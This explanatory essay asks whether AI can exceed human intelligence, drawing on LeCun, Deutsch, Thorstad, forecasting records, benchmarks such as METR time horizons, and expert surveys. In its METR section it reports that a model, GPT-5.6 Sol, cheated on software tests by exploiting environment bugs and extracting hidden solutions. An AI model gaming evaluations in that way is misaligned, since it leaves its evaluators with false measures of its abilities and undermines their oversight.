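Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, recently called human intelligence "quite specialized" in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. In December 2025 he went further and called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his argument that people seem general only because they judge by the problems they can imagine, and there are many they cannot.

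Demis Hassabis answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis argued that, given enough time, memory and data, a brain could in theory learn any computable task. He pointed out that people invented chess, science and modern engineering with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun replied that the brain may be able to compute anything in theory but is highly inefficient at most problems in practice, Webull reports.

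Some arithmetic supports LeCun. A row of 60 dots, each black or white, can show 2⁶⁰ patterns, or more than a billion billion. Storing a rule that sorts these patterns into two groups at random takes one bit per pattern, which is more than 10,000 bits for every connection between neurons in the brain, so nobody could learn such a rule. No practical machine could learn many such rules either, and hardly any would be useful. Hassabis has the better argument about problems with some structure, because people have learned to solve so many that their ancestors never faced.

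The disagreement matters less for the upper limit than it might seem, because if evolution specialised us for a narrow range of problems, machines should have more room to do better. LeCun seems to agree. He coauthored a paper, described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, that proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence as a better goal than AGI.

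### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes nearly the opposite view of people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls them universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program a better computer can, and Deutsch thinks understanding is universal in a similar way. If he is right, a machine could think faster or remember more than we do, but it could not have an explanation that we could never understand. People could also make up the difference in speed and memory by using computers.

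Even if Deutsch is right that every explanation is within human reach, which is hard to prove, the limit would apply only to what people could understand eventually. If an explanation took ten billion words to write down, someone who read 250 words a minute without ever stopping would need 76 years to read it. A machine that could read it in an hour would be able to use an explanation that the person could not.

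A system can also be universal and still be very bad at something. A program that checks every possible proof, starting with the shortest, will eventually prove every theorem that has a proof. It is universal in that sense, but it would take longer than the age of the universe to find most of the proofs that mathematicians have published. Similarly, two thinkers could both eventually reach the same explanation, one after ten wrong guesses and the other after ten billion.

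Speed and numbers alone can make a very large difference. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He says such a being would be many levels beyond us, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. The example applies only to the project's intellectual work, because enriching the uranium would still take much longer than a second.

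If people caught up with machines by adding computers to their brains, that would not show that nothing can exceed human intelligence. Chalmers measures human-level intelligence by people as they are now, and he counts people who think partly with non-biological parts as artificial systems.

### Diminishing returns

Improvements might also get smaller until progress stops. Suppose the first new generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the total improvement will never reach 22%. But diminishing returns do not always lead to a limit. If the improvements are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, so that the hundredth is 0.1%, there is no ceiling, although it takes about 620 generations to double the original level.

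Chalmers heard a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion at a discussion in Berkeley. A teacher in the audience suggested that a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". One reason to doubt this is that every new teacher has the same kind of brain, with the same limited capacity, whereas people who design machines can change the hardware as well as the training.

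In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes a detailed case for diminishing returns. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, though he is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. His objections therefore concern the rate of growth, and none of them establishes a ceiling without a further step.

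One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. This is a good reason to expect each step to take more work. But progress can continue for decades while research productivity falls, as it did with chips, and running more copies of the machines could supply a great deal of extra work.

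Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine for thinking and one for experiments. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need a year for the experiments, so it could speed up the project by at most ten times. Kelly similarly criticizes "thinkism", his term for the belief that thought alone can solve problems such as cancer. Experiments do take time, but doing ten years of research in one would already be far beyond human ability, and a better thinker might also need fewer experiments.

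Thorstad's most relevant evidence comes from a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Performance in chess and Go was measured by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%, or odds of ten to one. If every doubling of computing power added 50 points, a program level with the world champion would need 256 times as much computing power to lead by 400 points. Another 256-fold increase would extend the lead to 800 points and the odds to 100 to one. Whether returns are diminishing therefore depends partly on the scale, because the odds grow exponentially as the rating grows linearly. On either scale, the program would keep improving well past the champion.

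Thorstad has a stronger objection to the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that Turing was only a little better at design than an average person but achieved enormously more. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. So Chalmers has not shown that improvements will stay as large over dozens of generations. But Thorstad's objection doesn't establish that they will shrink to nothing once machines are near the human level. Even growth of 2% a year, which he considers far too slow for an intelligence explosion, would multiply intelligence by a thousand in about 350 years.

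### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits would hold for every possible mind. Weather is a good example because small errors in a forecast grow. If an error doubles every two days, then after *t* days

error = starting error × 2^(*t*/2)

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useful until it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. If the starting data are wrong by 0.1 degrees, the error reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Extending it by 20 days adds ten doublings, so the starting data must be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times more accurate, with an error of about 0.0001 degrees. Another 20 days would require data about a million times more accurate than the original. A more intelligent forecaster would not change these figures, because they already assume perfect calculations. Real weather is probably harder to predict,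 since errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster.

This may help explain why exponential increases in computing power have made weather forecasts only steadily better. Forecasts can still improve, up to a ceiling that depends mainly on the measuring instruments. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a program trained on past weather, beat a leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested. People can also deal with chaos without predicting it, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm without a forecast of next month's weather.

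Physics imposes other limits. No signal can travel faster than light, so one sent along the Earth's surface between two halves of a machine on opposite sides of the planet takes at least a fifteenth of a second. Chips cannot shrink forever either, and Thorstad writes that the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Computing also takes energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that there is a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or about seven million for each of the perhaps 10¹⁵ signals that neurons exchange in that time. Brains are very efficient compared with today's computers, but they seem to be far from the limit physics sets.

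A limit near the human level would need a cause. Skull size limits human brains, but it doesn't limit machines. Some tasks have a limit near the human level because people already do them perfectly, such as counting the chairs in a room. Others have one because people decide what counts as success. A machine may know more English words than anyone alive, but it cannot speak English more correctly than native speakers as a group, because their usage determines what is correct.

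## How have predictions about machine limits held up, and what do experts expect now?

Many people have named tasks that machines would never master, or years by which machines would catch up with us. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check, and these are among the best known:

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: within ten years a computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, about 30 years late |
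| 1964 | Arthur Samuel: in 20 years or so, businessmen may discuss tasks with computers almost as they do with employees | Chatbots made this common in about 2023, nearly 40 years late |
| 1965 | Simon: within 20 years machines will be able to do any work a man can do | They could not in 1985 and still cannot |
| 1965 | Hubert Dreyfus: no chess program can play even amateur chess | A program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967 |
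| 1979 | Douglas Hofstadter: any program that can beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence | Deep Blue could only play chess |
| 1997 | Piet Hut: it may be a hundred years before a computer beats people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later |
| 2022 | Yann LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
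| 2024 | Elon Musk: AI will be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on a set of puzzles that people can solve |

Simon announced the chess forecast in a talk in 1957 and published it with Newell the next year. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Simon still stood by it with three years left, at a time when no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. Simon had also predicted that a computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem by the same deadline. On a generous reading, this happened in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years.

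Dreyfus's remark accurately described the programs of 1965, though people often list it as a failed prediction. His argument about background knowledge did give readers a reason to expect that programs would stay weak. Hut, an astrophysicist, said only that it *may* take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at Go.

Other forecasts are too vague to score. According to Burck, Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that in thirty years the computer would "in many ways be smarter than men". By 1994 computers could calculate faster than people, but they could already do that when he made the prediction.

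Hofstadter's case is the most useful for the argument about a ceiling because he explained why he expected narrow programs to fail. He thought that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Claude Shannon had expected this kind of response. In 1950 he wrote that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*).

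Hofstadter was right to narrow the idea, since Deep Blue won by searching through a huge number of positions and could do nothing else. But someone who narrows the idea after every success can defend a ceiling forever. To avoid this, people have to say beforehand which result would change their minds.

### What a list of famous predictions can show

These predictions are famous partly because they went wrong, so the list is weak evidence of how often forecasters are right. The record is also biased because a claim that machines will *never* do something can be refuted but never confirmed. If people in 1960 had named 100 tasks that machines would never do, and were right about 90 of them, the record today would contain ten refuted claims and no confirmed ones.

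The list can still refute particular arguments, such as Hofstadter's about chess. Simon's failed predictions are also weak evidence for a ceiling, because a computer did beat the chess champion, though later than he predicted.

Forecasts are better evidence when the question was fixed in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists put the chance at 8.6%, and forecasters with an excellent record put it at 2.3%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

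*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the likelihood that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81%, and another quarter at only 30%. The following year, OpenAI presented a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

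These forecasts were too cautious, while Musk's, reported in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, was too bold. One possible reason is that the first two were about mathematics, where a program can often check the answer, while Musk's was about intelligence in general. A few forecasts are not enough to establish this pattern, but recent test results show a similar difference.

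### Where machines stand against people

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The score also depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that GPT-6 Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

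The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the text the model works from. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies, but the higher one suggests that much of the remaining gap between the model and people came from the harness.

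The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's math benchmark, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was tested on a corrected version with 43 problems. Nobody seems to have published a human score for these problems. In 2025, Epoch gave some easier FrontierMath problems to teams of mathematicians and other specialists, who had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19%, and the teams combined solved 35%.

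A single mathematician would almost certainly score much lower than GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, because the problems come from many different fields. But mathematicians as a group would score 100%, because they wrote all the problems and know the answers. The result is strong evidence that machines can outperform individuals at this kind of mathematics, but it does not show whether they can outperform the whole profession.

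METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. It has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ]

Here *t* is the time people need to do a task, and *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. An early version of Claude Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but its horizon for 80% success was about three hours.

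*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's 20 November update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week. It also reports that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be about tenfold a year.

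These figures are very uncertain. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, and Lee quotes one of its researchers calling the measurement "extremely noisy". One cause was a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. One more success among those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

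Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to measure. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimated its horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those attempts, and considered neither figure reliable.

The November update added much longer tasks, though the time people would need for them was estimated. It also added tasks that require judgement, on which people still did better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than human graders. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are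 improving rapidly*, evaluated only publicly available models, so unreleased ones may do better.

People also had an advantage in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% of speed took the volunteers 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve on the volunteers' result, with up to $10,000 each for computing. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work should yield about 4%. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and newer models have come out since. Agents seem to make quick gains on a small budget and then fall behind people as the budget grows.

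Progress has been steadier in ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate models' output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. That projection is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", so even a 97% success rate would not mean that models did the work better than people.

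In AI research, people and machines already work together, which makes them hard to compare. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR concluded on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic considered the most important evidence proprietary and removed it from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may miss the kind of judgement that its own later tests showed was lacking.

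### Do the tests measure the ability they name?

Chess was a poor test of general intelligence, and a modern benchmark could also be a poor test of the ability it is named after. Psychologists call this a question of *construct validity*. For example, someone who scores well on an honesty questionnaire may just be good at guessing which answers look honest.

The leaked answers and faulty marking found in SWE-bench Verified can affect other benchmarks too. Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that small changes that should make no difference, such as changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can also shift a model's score drastically.

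Using many tests reduces the effect of mistakes in any one of them, but it does not by itself show which ability the tests measure. When researchers analyse models' scores with the statistical methods that psychologists use for people, they find one strong factor behind nearly all the tests. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects the size of the model rather than general intelligence. Similarly, older children do better on every school test, so a researcher who ignored age might mistake its effect for a difference in intelligence.

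Kearns first accounts for model size and then looks for separate abilities. This method was better than one that relied mainly on size at predicting scores on tests it had not used, so progress on the problem is possible.

Lee raises a different doubt, that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear answers. At work, people often have to find out what needs doing, deal with colleagues, and change their goals along the way. Afterwards they may disagree about whether the result was good. A high score is therefore evidence only about the tasks in the test and others like them. That may be enough to refute the source limit, but refuting the upper limit requires a wide lead across many important tasks. For now, the tests of judgement are evidence against such a lead.

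Some achievements are valuable whether or not they are a valid measure of a machine's intelligence. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with a machine's help, would be one example.

### What researchers and the public expect

Surveys usually cover when machines will reach human level and seldom whether they can. One exception is an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9%, or four people, thought AGI impossible. The survey defined AGI as matching a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. About 22% thought it already existed, and 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small for exact conclusions, but outright belief in a ceiling was rare among respondents.

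AI Impacts runs a much larger survey and published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

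When the survey researchers asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 estimate. This is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. The researchers do not know why the gap is so large, but it is a reason not to treat 2042 as precise.

The single date also hides a lot of disagreement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives a few years with a probability for each, and analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose one researcher is certain that such machines will exist by 2030, and another is certain that they won't exist this century. The average of their curves gives a 50% chance by 2030, which neither researcher believes.

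The sample may be biased too. People who expect little from AI may be less likely to choose it as a career, which would make the forecasts too early. But researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented. The answers also date from December 2024, before most of the results described above.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

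Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The other 20% includes the possibility of wars, bans and disagreement about the definition, so it need not reflect belief in a ceiling.

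The same panel was too cautious on at least one question. The median forecast in each of the three groups of forecasters, including members of the public, was that METR's 80% horizon would be between three and four hours at the end of 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

Another survey, in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the sample was 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% in North America. People often cite this result as evidence that machines will not catch up with us, but the question was about a method, so a respondent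 could doubt that scaling will work and still expect a different method to succeed by 2042.

Where researchers work seems to affect what they expect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI systems could come to improve themselves repeatedly, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers know more about the newest systems and have more to gain if those systems succeed.

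The public expects slower progress than the companies do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Some of this gap may exist because software work is easier for AI than nursing or plumbing.

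Some specialists have become much more alarmed since these surveys. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known scenario AI 2027, as saying in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all". The magazine reports that even among people who worry about such risks, most think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away.

### LeCun, Marcus, Hinton and Amodei

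Four of the best-known participants in this debate disagree sharply about language models, but all of them think machines can eventually surpass people.

LeCun still holds that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from seeing and moving, and he wants machines to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. In effect, he accepts the source limit for text but rejects any limit on machines in general. His example of the table failed, either because people had written enough about such things or because models could work out the rest, but other facts about the physical world may be harder to get from text.

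Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks depend too much on similarity to their training data and become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. He wants to combine them with programs that reason by explicit rules. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He rejects the belief that larger networks will be enough, but he does not claim that minds do something no computer can do. The recent proofs arguably give his view some support, because the models worked with proof checkers, which follow explicit rules.

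At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, disputes the source limit. He likes to cite an experiment in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from training labels that were half wrong, yet misread only about 5% of new digits. If the wrong labels are spread over the other nine digits, the right label is still the most common, so the network can find it much as a majority vote would. Hinton compares the network to a student who becomes better than a poor adviser. He also argues that digital minds have an advantage over human ones because identical copies can share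 what each has learned.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and has a commercial interest in being right, disputes the upper limit. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he saw no ceiling below human level and thought the room above it would depend on the field. He expected a great deal of room in biology, where people struggle with the complexity of living things, and perhaps much less in settling human conflicts. Gizmodo reports that in January 2025 he predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. METR's tests of judgement suggest that publicly available models had not reached that point in November 2026, but his deadline runs until the end of 2027.
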